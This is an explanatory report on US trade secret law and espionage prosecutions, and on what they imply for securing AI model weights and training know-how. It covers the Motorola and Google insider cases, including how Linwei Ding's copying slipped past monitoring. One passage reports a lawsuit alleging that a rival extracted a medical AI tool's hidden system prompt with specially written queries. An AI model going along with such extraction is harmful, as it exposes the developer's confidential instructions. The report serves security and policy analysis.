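# What trade secret lawsuits and espionage prosecutions imply for securing frontier model weights

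## Model weights, algorithmic secrets and the law that protects them

Companies that build advanced AI models keep much of what makes those models valuable secret. The trained models sit on guarded servers, and customers use them through an app or a programming interface. Staff share the knowledge of how to train them. Security controls are meant to stop anyone from taking a copy of any of this, while trade secret law is mostly used after a theft. In the United States, where most of the cases are, a company can sue a former employee or a rival who took its secrets, and federal prosecutors can charge the thief with a crime, a more serious one if the thief meant to help a foreign government. Companies seldom describe their own security failures in public, so the court files from these cases are among the better sources on how insiders (employees, contractors and others with authorized access)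 take valuable material and what the owner had done to prevent it.

### What a copy of the weights is worth

A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts billions of them until the model performs well on its data. The result is a very large file, and anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model.

Model weights are a tempting target because nearly all the expense comes before they exist. RAND (2024), in a study of how to secure weights, described them as the culmination of everything that is hard about training: computing power, data and improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions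 of dollars. A thief avoids that expense and, by RAND's account, needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND estimated the cost of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and a capable thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. *CloakLM* (2026), a technical paper on hiding weights in the memory of rented chips, states that a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

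A thief who steals a model's weights gets nearly the full value of the model, but not the training data or the staff who will build the next one. The stolen copy also loses value as newer models come out, and serving millions of customers takes a great deal of hardware. These limits make the thief a weaker competitor but do little to prevent misuse. Bengio and colleagues point out that a thief could strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and would face none of the reputational, legal or commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. The owner also cannot recall copies once they have spread.

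### Know-how that leaves on paper or in memory

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished know-how for building models, such as training methods, architectures, data recipes and infrastructure designs. An architecture is far smaller than a frontier model's weights, and RAND observed that it can leave over a network or "in the mind of an engineer". The weights run to terabytes, so a security team has a better chance of noticing when someone moves them. More people also need access to the architecture, because researchers and engineers have to see a design to improve it, whereas most work that uses the weights can go through an interface that returns the model's answers without exposing the file.

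Know-how can also leak through conversation. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors in California have charged a former OpenAI engineer who allegedly hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room to capture confidential talk about the company's technology. The judge has set trial for 20 January 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*. The allegation has not been proved, but if it is true, limits on file transfers would not have prevented the recording.

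Stolen weights give the thief a working model, but only one version of one model. A thief who steals a training recipe must still pay for the chips, the data and the training run, but a good recipe may improve every model the thief trains from then on.

### The statutory definition, element by element

The definition of "trade secret" in 18 U.S.C. § 1839(3) governs federal civil suits and both federal trade secret crimes. The text, in GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers almost any kind of useful information that meets two conditions. The owner must have "taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined (18 U.S.C.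 § 1839(3))*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California, splits the second condition into separate tests of secrecy and value. Weights, source code, a training recipe and a system prompt (the hidden instructions a developer gives a model before a user's conversation begins) differ in how well they meet each test.

All four are kinds of information that can be trade secrets. The statute's list includes methods, processes, programs and codes, "whether tangible or intangible", however they are stored. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says trade secret law can cover weight values, and the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Developing and protecting AI systems* also lists weights and parameters. A recipe that exists only in an employee's head may also qualify, because the Ninth Circuit instruction covers memorized facts that meet the rest of the definition,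 though not the employee's personal skills. It is hard to separate a secret recipe from an engineer's skill in AI research, where much of the expertise consists of knowing what to try and what has already failed.

The four differ in how easily they meet the secrecy requirement. Since Congress changed the wording in 2016, the test has been whether the information is generally known to people who could profit from it, rather than to the public, so a technique that every AI lab knows fails even if nobody else knows it. Weights pass easily, because a rival that trained a comparable model at comparable cost would not arrive at the same numbers. Unpublished source code generally passes too, and Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, note that it can remain a trade secret after the owner has distributed the compiled program. A training recipe can lose its secrecy more easily, because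 the statute treats reverse engineering and independent derivation as lawful, and a rival lab working on the same problems may find the same trick and publish it. A company can still claim a particular combination of steps, since the definition includes compilations, but it would have to show that the combination was not common knowledge.

The system prompt is the hardest of these assets to protect as a trade secret, because users can sometimes get a model to recite it. OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in 2025, alleging that Pathway had extracted its system prompt with specially written queries. Pathway replied that querying a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering, an argument described on JD Supra. No judge ruled on that argument in the suit. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After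 Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence dropped the case after another defendant, Doximity, bought Pathway, and that it planned to press the same allegations against Doximity. A similar suit against Veracity Health ended in a settlement, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

Economic value is easy to show for the weights of a leading model and for a recipe that saves a competitor months of failed experiments. Source code varies in value, since much of it is routine and any competent team could write it. OpenEvidence called its prompt an extremely valuable asset. Some prompts may be, but a defendant can always argue that a capable engineer would have written something as good in a week.

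The remaining element, reasonable measures, is the only one that depends on how the owner behaves rather than on what the information is. If two companies held equally valuable weights and only one guarded them, only that company would have a trade secret. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has no trade secret in them. Source code can leak through carelessness. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source files for about three hours. A training recipe is hard to guard because so many people need it for their work. A system prompt is hard to guard because the product uses it in every conversation with the public. Case law determines how much protection is enough, and judges have not required perfection.

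### Why patents and copyright fit weights poorly

A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly in return for disclosing the invention. That does not suit a company whose advantage depends on keeping its weights secret, and Mayer Brown doubts that weight values would be eligible for a patent anyway. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably does not cover weights either, because an automated process creates them and copyright requires a human author. Even if a court found enough human authorship, they think it would likely treat the weights as functional, and copyright does not protect function.

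After copies of its Llama model appeared online in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests under US copyright law to sites that hosted them. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the requests. Copyright is a better fit for human-written source code than for model weights. Trade secret law is the main legal protection for weights.

### Three routes to court

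An owner can bring a civil suit under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), state law, or both, because the federal statute leaves state remedies in place. Almost every state has adopted some version of a model law, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Only federal prosecutors can bring the two criminal charges, theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) and economic espionage (§ 1831). The table is based on WIPO's reproduction of the statutes, and its civil column describes the DTSA.

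| | Civil suit (DTSA, § 1836) | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings it | The owner of the secret | Federal prosecutors | Federal prosecutors |
| Main things to prove | A trade secret tied to interstate or foreign commerce; the defendant acquired, used or disclosed it, and knew or had reason to know of the improper means or breach of duty behind it | The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received the secret, meant it to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner; the same tie to commerce | The defendant knowingly took, copied, sent or received the secret, and intended or knew that this would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
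| Standard of proof | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
| Remedy or maximum penalty for a person | Injunction; damages for loss and unjust enrichment, or a reasonable royalty; up to twice the damages on top for willful and malicious conduct; sometimes attorney's fees | 10 years in prison per count, and a fine | 15 years in prison per count, and a fine of up to $5 million |
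| Maximum fine for an organization | None (the civil remedies apply) | $5 million or three times the secret's value to the organization, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value to the organization, whichever is greater |

The civil suit is, in principle, the easiest of the three to win. The owner need not show that the defendant wanted to hurt anyone. Acquiring the secret can be enough for liability, even if the defendant never uses it, and a company that hires the thief may be liable if it had reason to know where the material came from. In extraordinary circumstances, a court can order marshals to seize the stolen material before the defendant has heard of the suit. But a judge may not bar someone from taking a new job merely because of what that person knows, which matters a good deal when the secret is a method that an engineer remembers. The owner must sue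 within three years of when it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence.

Prosecutors under § 1832 must prove that the defendant intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and that the defendant intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. A civil plaintiff doesn't have to prove either. An engineer who kept old files out of carelessness may have broken a contract without committing this crime. The crime doesn't have to involve a foreign state, and attempts and conspiracies carry the same maximum sentence as a completed theft.

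Under § 1831, unlike § 1832, prosecutors need not show that the defendant intended to injure the owner or that the benefit was economic, so a military or political advantage would do. They must, however, show that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government or a "foreign instrumentality" or agent of one. A foreign company qualifies as an instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, manages or dominates it. Proving that about a start-up or a research institute abroad can take up most of the prosecution's effort.

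### What is publicly known about theft of weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public in the year since.

According to RAND, the weights of a leading model had leaked irretrievably at least once by 2024, and perhaps twice. The first was Llama, which Meta had shared with approved researchers before someone posted it publicly. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024. In both cases the developer had already shared the weights with selected outsiders, so neither is strong evidence of how well a closed company's defenses would hold against a thief.

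Most known cases of taking or copying from AI companies do not involve model weights. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, took documents about the company's AI computing infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced his original indictment on four counts under § 1832 in 2024. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported that he has since been convicted and is appealing. Anthropic alleges that seven China-based labs copied abilities of its Claude models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation can give a rival much of what a model does without the weights file leaving the owner's servers.

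The lack of court cases over stolen model weights offers little reassurance. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company might never notice the theft. A company that did notice would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and an intelligence service that succeeded would be unlikely to announce it. Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. For now, anyone using court cases to learn about weight theft has to reason from thefts of documents, code and designs, which are smaller and easier to carry.

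Court cases are also hard to use this way because an owner can win a suit over a completed theft even though its precautions failed at least once. The judge or jury decides whether the owner's efforts to keep the secret were reasonable, while whoever guards a frontier model's weights has to ask whether those efforts would have prevented the theft.

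## What courts accept as reasonable secrecy measures

Congress did not say which secrecy measures are reasonable, so judges decide case by case. They often draw on older rulings under state law, where the test is much the same.

### Weighing precautions against their cost

Later courts often cite *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, which the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1991. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and replacement parts. It sometimes hired outside machine shops to make the parts and had to give them detailed drawings that it otherwise tried to keep secret. According to the opinion, which WIPO reproduces, two employees with access to the drawings later joined DEV, a competitor. Rockwell had fired one of them after a security guard caught him taking drawings out of the plant. During the lawsuit, Rockwell found 100 of its drawings in DEV's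 possession, and DEV could not show which customer or machine shop had lawfully supplied them.

DEV argued that Rockwell had been too careless to have any trade secrets. Rockwell kept its drawings in a vault, in a building that only authorized staff could enter, and its 200 engineers signed confidentiality agreements. But the engineers could make copies to work from, and so could the machine shops, which had also signed agreements. Rockwell never enforced the clause that required the shops to return the drawings, and it let even the losing bidders keep theirs. Tens of thousands of copies were outside the vault. The trial judge agreed with DEV and gave it summary judgment, a ruling without a trial that is proper only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

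Judge Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court, reversed. He wrote that how much precaution is reasonable depends on costs and benefits that differ from one business to the next, and that a judge can settle the question without a trial only in an extreme case. Precautions can reduce productivity as well as cost money. If Rockwell had banned copying, its engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and the machine shops could not have made the parts. "Perfect security is not optimum security," he concluded. Rockwell could have done more, and the question for a jury was whether the extra security would have been worth the extra cost. The court held only that a jury could find Rockwell's measures reasonable.

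Posner also explained why the law requires precautions. If an owner guards a secret closely, a rival who has it probably obtained it wrongfully. Spending on security is also evidence that the secret is valuable, and a court has little reason to protect a secret that its owner made no serious effort to protect. If the owner has let the information become public, anyone could have taken it lawfully, so damages would be a windfall. None of these reasons requires security good enough to stop a determined thief.

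An owner also doesn't have to foresee every method of spying. In 1969 two photographers flew over a half-built DuPont plant in Beaumont, Texas, and took pictures for a client they refused to name. Parts of the plant were still visible from above, and DuPont said a skilled person could use the pictures to work out its secret process for making methanol. The photographers replied that they had flown in public airspace and had not trespassed or betrayed anyone's confidence. In *E. I. du Pont de Nemours v. Christopher* (1970), another opinion in WIPO's collection, the Fifth Circuit held that DuPont could still sue them. The court said that a roof over the construction site would have been an enormous expense to defeat "a school boy's trick". Owners might have to build ordinary fences and roofs, but "an impenetrable fortress is an unreasonable requirement", and they need not guard against spying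 that they could not anticipate, detect or prevent.

That reasoning would help an AI company whose weights an intelligence service had stolen by a previously unseen method. It would help less if an employee had copied files to a personal account, which security teams expect. Some attacks fall between these cases because researchers have described them publicly for years, but few companies could stop them. A company could not claim that such an attack was unanticipated, but it might argue that it could not have prevented the attack at a sensible cost, and the Fifth Circuit's wording seems to allow that argument.

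### Security that failed and still counted

In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the owner's measures were reasonable, but not that they worked. The defendants in *United States v. Liew* (2017), a case about DuPont's technology for making titanium dioxide, argued that prosecutors should have had to show that nobody had ever disclosed it. The Ninth Circuit held instead that proof of reasonable measures was enough, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage*. In the comment on its model jury instruction, the Ninth Circuit now tells trial judges that the government need not "prove a negative".

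The same court had already accepted fairly ordinary precautions. In *United States v. Chung*, Judge Susan Graber (2011) upheld the economic espionage convictions of Dongfan "Greg" Chung, an engineer who had worked on the space shuttle for Boeing and for a company whose space division Boeing bought. Federal agents found more than 300,000 pages of company documents at his home. Prosecutors charged him over six documents, and Chung argued that four of them, about a shuttle antenna, were not trade secrets.

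Boeing had not locked up the four documents, but its guards checked identification at the door, and it reserved the right to search employees' belongings and cars. It also trained staff not to share documents with outsiders and had them sign confidentiality agreements, as Chung had done. Two of the four documents carried a proprietary marking. Graber held that this was sufficient evidence of reasonable measures for all four. An appeals court reviewing a conviction asks only whether any rational judge or jury could have reached it, so the ruling does not show that Boeing's security was good. Despite these measures, 300,000 pages left the company.

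The trial of Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola, produced a much fuller account of how a large technology company protected its documents. Jin downloaded thousands of them in February 2007, shortly before she was due to fly to China on a one-way ticket. In *United States v. Hanjuan Jin* (2012), Judge Rubén Castillo, who heard the case without a jury, went through Motorola's measures one by one. The company had 40 security employees on its campus, gates and doors that opened with access cards, and cameras on every door. Its computer network had two layers of firewalls, intrusion detection and a 24-hour monitoring center. Employees classified the documents they wrote at one of four levels of sensitivity. Staff received annual training and were told to clear their desks at night, and in February 2007 auditors were checking work areas at random two or three times a week.

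Castillo also recorded that these measures did little to stop Jin. She kept her network access throughout a long medical leave and logged in remotely 40 times in 2006, including from a computer at another company. She took more than a thousand documents from Compass, Motorola's internal document-sharing system, most of them in a short time, and many had nothing to do with her job. Motorola kept records of who opened each file on Compass, but its monitoring center did not watch those records. It had no alarm for heavy downloading because an alarm would have produced too many false positives. Camera footage from the night of February 26 shows Jin carrying two bags past security, and nobody stopped her. She came back in, then left again with her arms full of papers and binders while a security officer held the door for her.

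Castillo admitted that there were gaps and that some measures had been ineffective. Motorola could have monitored Compass and remote logins for unusual use, reviewed employees' access regularly, disabled USB ports or searched every bag. These steps would have cost more, he wrote, and Motorola's measures were not unreasonable just because it could have done more. He found the secrecy-measures element proved beyond a reasonable doubt. He also rejected Jin's argument that the documents could not be trade secrets because Motorola had given them its second-highest classification, while its policy put trade secrets in the highest. The statute's definition determines what is a trade secret, and a company's labels are only evidence.

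On appeal, Jin argued that the documents had no economic value and that she had not meant or expected to harm Motorola. The adequacy of Motorola's security came up only as evidence of value. In *United States v. Jin*, Posner (2013) affirmed the conviction, reasoning that Motorola would not have paid for "elaborate precautions" if it had not feared the consequences of losing the secret. He added that Jin had "skillfully circumvented" them, though the footage suggests that she did not need much skill.

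Reasonable measures were also part of what prosecutors had to prove against Linwei Ding, so the jury that convicted him must have accepted Google's.

### How owners lose

Owners who fail to show reasonable secrecy measures have usually given the information to someone without a binding promise to keep it secret. In *Yellowfin Yachts, Inc. v. Barker Boatworks, LLC* (2018), a fishing boat builder sued its former employee Kevin Barker over customer records he had taken to a rival business. Yellowfin kept the records on a password-protected system, and fewer than 5% of its employees could see them. The Eleventh Circuit, applying Florida law, called these positive steps. But Yellowfin had encouraged Barker to keep the records on his own phone and laptop without telling him how to secure them, and he had refused to sign an agreement that would have bound him to confidentiality. The company never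 marked the records confidential, and it did not ask him to return or delete them when he left. The court held that no reasonable jury could find Yellowfin's efforts reasonable, because the company had "effectively abandoned all oversight".

Yellowfin's case reached the evidence-gathering stage. Turret Labs, which made scheduling and payment software for air cargo, lost earlier, at the pleading stage, where the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they support a plausible claim. It had licensed its software to Lufthansa's cargo business, which decided who could use it. Turret Labs alleged that a competitor got access by posing as a legitimate shipping agent and copied the program. It listed many precautions, including servers in monitored cages and passwords for approved users, but did not allege that Lufthansa or any user had promised to keep the software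 confidential.

In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a trade secret claim. The claimed secret was mainly what the software did, which every user could see, so the court called the secured servers "largely irrelevant". The ruling is a summary order and does not bind later courts, but its reasoning is sound. Under that reasoning, a company's precautions may be adequate for one asset and useless for another. Secured servers do little to keep a chatbot's behavior secret, since customers can see it, but they do protect the weights, which customers never receive.

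In *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*, Rebecca Trinidad, who sued without a lawyer, alleged that OpenAI had taken frameworks for AI systems that she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. The Northern District of California dismissed her claims for good in January 2026 because she had alleged no measures to keep the frameworks secret. By working on them in ChatGPT, she had also disclosed them to OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential. Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms gave her ownership of the output, but the judge answered that owning information does not make it secret. She also argued that the terms were unfair and imposed on her. The judge considered this irrelevant because she had consented to the disclosure whether or not a court would enforce the contract.

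Almost any court would have dismissed such a weak complaint, but the court's reasoning still matters to companies whose engineers use outside AI tools. An employee who pastes unpublished training code into a personal chatbot account may be disclosing it in the same way. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* suggests that a business license could solve the problem if the provider promises not to train on the customer's data or pass it on, since such a promise works much like a confidentiality agreement with a consultant. No court has decided whether such a license is enough. According to the article, a license alone probably would not be, and judges would likely also ask who could use the tool, what they could enter and whether the users had been trained.

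Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review* reports that in 2025 the Fourth Circuit revived a federal trade secret claim in which the only protection at issue was in employment contracts. Samuel Sherbrooke Corporate, an insurance company, alleged that three insiders had used its pricing software to set up a competitor. Their contracts contained confidentiality clauses and gave the company ownership of what they made at work. The trial judge thought this inadequate and dismissed the claim. The appeals court held that what is reasonable depends on the secret and its setting, and that the contracts were enough at the pleading stage. The company could still lose later, once there was evidence about how it had handled the code.

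Greenberg Traurig contrasts this with *Snyder v. Beam Technologies*, which the Tenth Circuit decided in the same year. Snyder had emailed himself a list of more than 40,000 insurance brokers from a previous employer's records. He later accidentally sent it to several colleagues at his new company, then told the chief executive he had done so on purpose. He had not protected the list with a password, confidentiality label or agreement. The court upheld judgment against him and said that reasonable measures meant more than normal business precautions. The two rulings conflict less than that phrase suggests because, unlike Snyder, the owner in the other case had binding promises from everyone involved and was only at the start of its case.

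### Which measures carry the most weight

No court has published a ranking of secrecy measures, but the cases suggest a rough order.

| Measure | How courts have treated it |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements | Courts rely on these most. They were enough to start a case in *Samuel Sherbrooke*, and their absence was central in *Turret Labs* and hurt the owner in *Yellowfin* and *Snyder*. |
| Need-to-know access | Strong evidence when the owner enforces it, as Motorola partly did. It counted for little in *Yellowfin* once the records were on a personal laptop. |
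| Marking documents as confidential | Helpful, but courts forgive gaps. Boeing had marked two of the four disputed documents in *Chung*, and Motorola had used a lower label than its policy called for. |
| Passwords and locked rooms | Courts expect them, but they did not save Yellowfin or Turret Labs. |
| Exit procedures | Seldom decisive alone. Yellowfin's failure to ask for its records back counted against it, while Rockwell's habit of leaving drawings with machine shops did not sink its case. |
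| Logging and monitoring | Little weight so far. Motorola kept access records for Compass without watching them and still met the test. |

Confidentiality agreements come first among secrecy measures because many trade secret cases involve a broken promise. A signed agreement shows that the recipient knew the information was secret and had a duty to protect it, and it lets the owner share the secret with people who need it. The Ninth Circuit made a similar point in *InteliClear v. ETC Global Holdings* (2020), which the Second Circuit cited. In that case, the owner had encrypted its source code and required customers to agree to confidentiality.

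Telling employees what is secret also counts as a secrecy measure. Graber cited an earlier case about a restaurant company, Buffets, Inc., that let employees take its job manuals home without telling them that the manuals were secret or how to protect them. The manuals were not trade secrets. She took her standard examples from the commentary to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act: advising employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling entry to the plant. A federal court in Hawaii was still using the Ninth Circuit's list in February 2025, although the commentary was written with paper files and factories in mind.

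Someone trying to prevent theft would rank these measures very differently. An agreement won't stop an engineer who has already decided to break it, and a confidentiality label may help a thief choose what to copy. Monitoring has mattered least in court, but it was the measure that might have caught Jin while she was downloading. A company can do well on the legal test with contracts, training and sensible access lists, which are mostly cheap, and still be easy to steal from.

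### A worked example of the cost-benefit test

Posner did not put numbers into his test, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose an AI company would lose $3 billion if someone stole its best model's weights, and the chance of that happening in any year is 5%. Its expected loss is the chance multiplied by the damage, or $150 million a year. New controls costing $50 million a year would cut the chance to 2% and the expected loss to $60 million. That $90 million reduction exceeds the cost of the controls by $40 million, so the company ought to buy them.

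The answer depends heavily on the probabilities, which nobody knows because there is no long record of weight thefts from which to estimate them. If the controls cut the chance only to 3.5%, they would save $45 million and no longer pay for themselves. The controls also cost more than their budget, because they slow research. Researchers waiting for permission to run an experiment are like Posner's engineers huddled over one drawing. A slowdown worth $40 million a year would wipe out the entire gain in the first calculation.

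The most serious omission is harm to people outside the company. If a thief used the model for cyberattacks or to help develop weapons, most of the victims would be neither shareholders nor customers. Suppose further controls would cost $150 million a year and reduce the chance of theft from 2% to 1%. They would save the company an expected $30 million a year, so it would decline to buy them. If the theft would also do $20 billion of damage to others, the total expected saving would be $230 million a year, and the controls would be well worth buying. The company has no financial reason to count that damage unless someone can make it pay for it.

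Courts make a similar comparison of costs and risks in negligence cases, but there they consider harm to other people. Trade secret law protects the owner, so a judge has no particular reason to ask how a theft would affect anyone else. A finding that a company's measures were reasonable is therefore very little evidence that they were enough to keep the public safe.

Judges do not calculate these costs and benefits. Castillo wrote that better monitoring and bag searches would have cost Motorola more, but he did not estimate how much more or what they would have prevented. Disabling USB ports, for instance, might have cost little. In practice, the cost-benefit test has given owners a good deal of latitude.

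### Should the standard rise with the stakes?

Posner's test supports the argument that a company with a multibillion-dollar model should have to do more than a boat builder with a customer list, because more precautions are worth their cost when the possible loss is larger or theft is more likely. Courts already say that reasonableness depends on the nature of the secret and its circumstances, so they would not need a new rule to ask more of an AI company than of Yellowfin.

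The standard also rose as the internet spread. IPWatchdog recounts that companies had to adopt passwords, firewalls, encryption and monitoring, and those that were slow to do so risked losing protection for their secrets. Gershenson and Pope observe that precautions against stagecoach robbery would not satisfy a court when the threat is digital piracy. For AI models that the public can use, they think reasonableness may come to require measures beyond "ordinary NDA-and-password hygiene", such as testing whether users can extract hidden instructions, logging what users do and narrowing their credentials. Their example is OpenEvidence, which said it had protected its system prompt with encryption, confidentiality agreements, terms of use and training against extraction. Pathway allegedly got in by using a healthcare provider's identification number. Gershenson and Pope note that if such an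 easily obtained number was enough, a defendant will argue that the system was effectively open.

One objection to a higher bar is that it burdens the victim. If an owner's security falls short, its information is no longer a trade secret, and the person who took it may escape trade secret liability. In a criminal case, the thief could go free because the company's security was poor, which is an odd result if the bar was raised because the theft endangered the public. The Fifth Circuit raised the moral objection in *Christopher*, where it refused to make owners take unreasonable precautions against things that other people ought not to do.

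Another objection is economic. Posner warned in *Rockwell* that if the law protected only owners who took extravagant measures, companies would have less reason to invest in discovering anything. Gershenson and Pope describe a possible arms race in which companies keep adding protections to preserve their legal rights, using money that could have gone to research. This objection is weaker for precautions that are worth buying anyway. In the worked example, the first set of controls saves more than it costs, so requiring it would not waste money. Companies waste money when they buy measures mainly to look good to a jury.

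A rule that requires more security for more valuable secrets is easier to defend than one that requires more security against more skilled thieves. If a company had to match the best attacker likely to target it, it would tend to lose its rights exactly when a very capable attacker had beaten very good security. Under *Christopher*, by contrast, the harder a method is to foresee or stop, the less the owner has to do about it. A court could sensibly require more of an AI company against ordinary insiders, who are a known and manageable threat, without requiring it to defeat a foreign intelligence service before it may sue.

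Even then, the legal threat might not change much about how well a company guards its weights, because the company already stands to lose the weights themselves. The prospect of also losing a lawsuit adds little, especially if the thief is in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. A jury would also decide what was reasonable years after the company had to choose its controls. The threat would matter more for source code and training recipes, where the likely defendant is a former employee or a rival in the United States and a lawsuit can still recover something. Under either standard, losing a trade secret claim would not make the company pay for the harm to outsiders in the worked example.

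## The Google case: United States v. Ding

Linwei Ding's trial is probably the closest any American criminal trial has come so far to a case of frontier AI theft, though nobody accused him of taking model weights. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. While still at Google, he took a job at one Chinese start-up, founded another and copied more than a thousand internal documents to a personal account. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, later threw out the espionage convictions and sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison.

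### What Ding copied

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced the original four-count indictment, sorts the alleged secrets into seven categories. Three concern Tensor Processing Units, the chips that Google designs for AI. Two concern Google's systems for graphics processors (GPUs), which it buys from another company. The other two concern a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together, the documents described how Google links thousands of chips into a supercomputer that can train and run large models.

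These are algorithmic secrets about infrastructure. A rival could use them to build a better data center, but would still have to train a model there. None of the seven categories includes weights, although Ding's job also gave him access to confidential information about the models that ran on the system.

Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages and built their case on 105 of those documents, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The full set fits on an ordinary memory stick, so moving it is much harder to notice than moving terabytes of weights.

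### Google's precautions

The secrecy measures that prosecutors listed in the indictment were more sophisticated than Motorola's in the *Jin* case.

Google had guards across its campus, cameras at most building entrances, and doors that opened with employee badges. Some floors were open only to certain staff, and employees had to escort their guests. Only devices that Google had identified and authenticated could connect to the corporate network, and employees needed both a password and a second proof of identity. Software monitored and logged certain data transfers, including uploads to outside storage services.

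The company also combined badge records with the network addresses from which employees logged in, and automated tools and human analysts checked the results. If someone's badge opened a door in one place while their account was in use somewhere else, the system was supposed to alert the security team. Employees had to report remote work from abroad, and Google automatically limited network access for those traveling to certain countries, including China.

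Prosecutors said only employees whose duties related to the alleged secrets could see them. Every employee signed an agreement to hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and keep no copies after leaving. Ding signed his in February 2019, and he signed the code of conduct the day after he started work. Employees also had security training when they joined and periodically afterward.

### Nineteen months without detection

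According to an account of the trial in The Wire China, a news magazine, Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020, and six companies had considered him, but little came of it. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files to his personal account. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600, and he continued until 2 May 2023.

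Security staff testified about why they had missed Ding's copying. The software that tracked uploads and downloads on company devices recorded six million events a day, and a broader system recorded about three trillion data points. Matt Linton, who worked on the investigation, said that Ding's copying method removed identifying information that the monitoring software relied on to flag a transfer.

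If each document counted as one event, Ding's uploads made up roughly one in every 1.7 million events over those 11 months, and even on 21 May they were only about one in 46,500. Nobody could find them by reading through the logs. But a company can also compare each employee's activity with that employee's usual habits, which doesn't require recognizing what is in the files. Sending 129 files to a personal account in one day would be unusual for most engineers.

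Google did notice a later, much smaller upload. On about 2 December 2023, Ding sent 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, which made investigators suspect he was planning to leave and recruit colleagues. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December, while Ding was in China.

Ding told Fuller that he had kept the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He then signed what Google calls a self-deletion affidavit, stating that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public Google information. The statement was false, because the earlier files were still in his first account. Fuller closed the case.

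This was a more serious failure than missing the original uploads, because by then Google had a named suspect and the records it needed. When investigators searched Ding's network history three weeks later, they found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The same search on 8 December would presumably have found them, but Fuller had accepted Ding's word.

The location alert didn't help either. While Ding was in China, he had an intern scan his badge at his California office on 4, 6 and 8 December. The alert was meant to detect this sort of mismatch, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office. If so, the badge records were unreliable well beyond Ding's case. The limits on network access from China also didn't prevent the December upload.

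Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024 and resigned on 26 December 2023. A tip from outside the company finally exposed him. On 24 November he had pitched his own start-up, Zhisuan, at an investor event in Beijing run by MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds founders. One of his slides proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Google learned of the presentation late on 28 December, and nobody has publicly identified who sent the tip.

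Google suspended Ding's network access within about an hour. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his laptop. Google did not completely lock the laptop until about half an hour later. The deletions helped him little, because Google had its logs and the FBI later obtained the contents of his personal accounts. Prosecutors say Google discovered the earlier uploads on about 29 December, some 19 months after the first one. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

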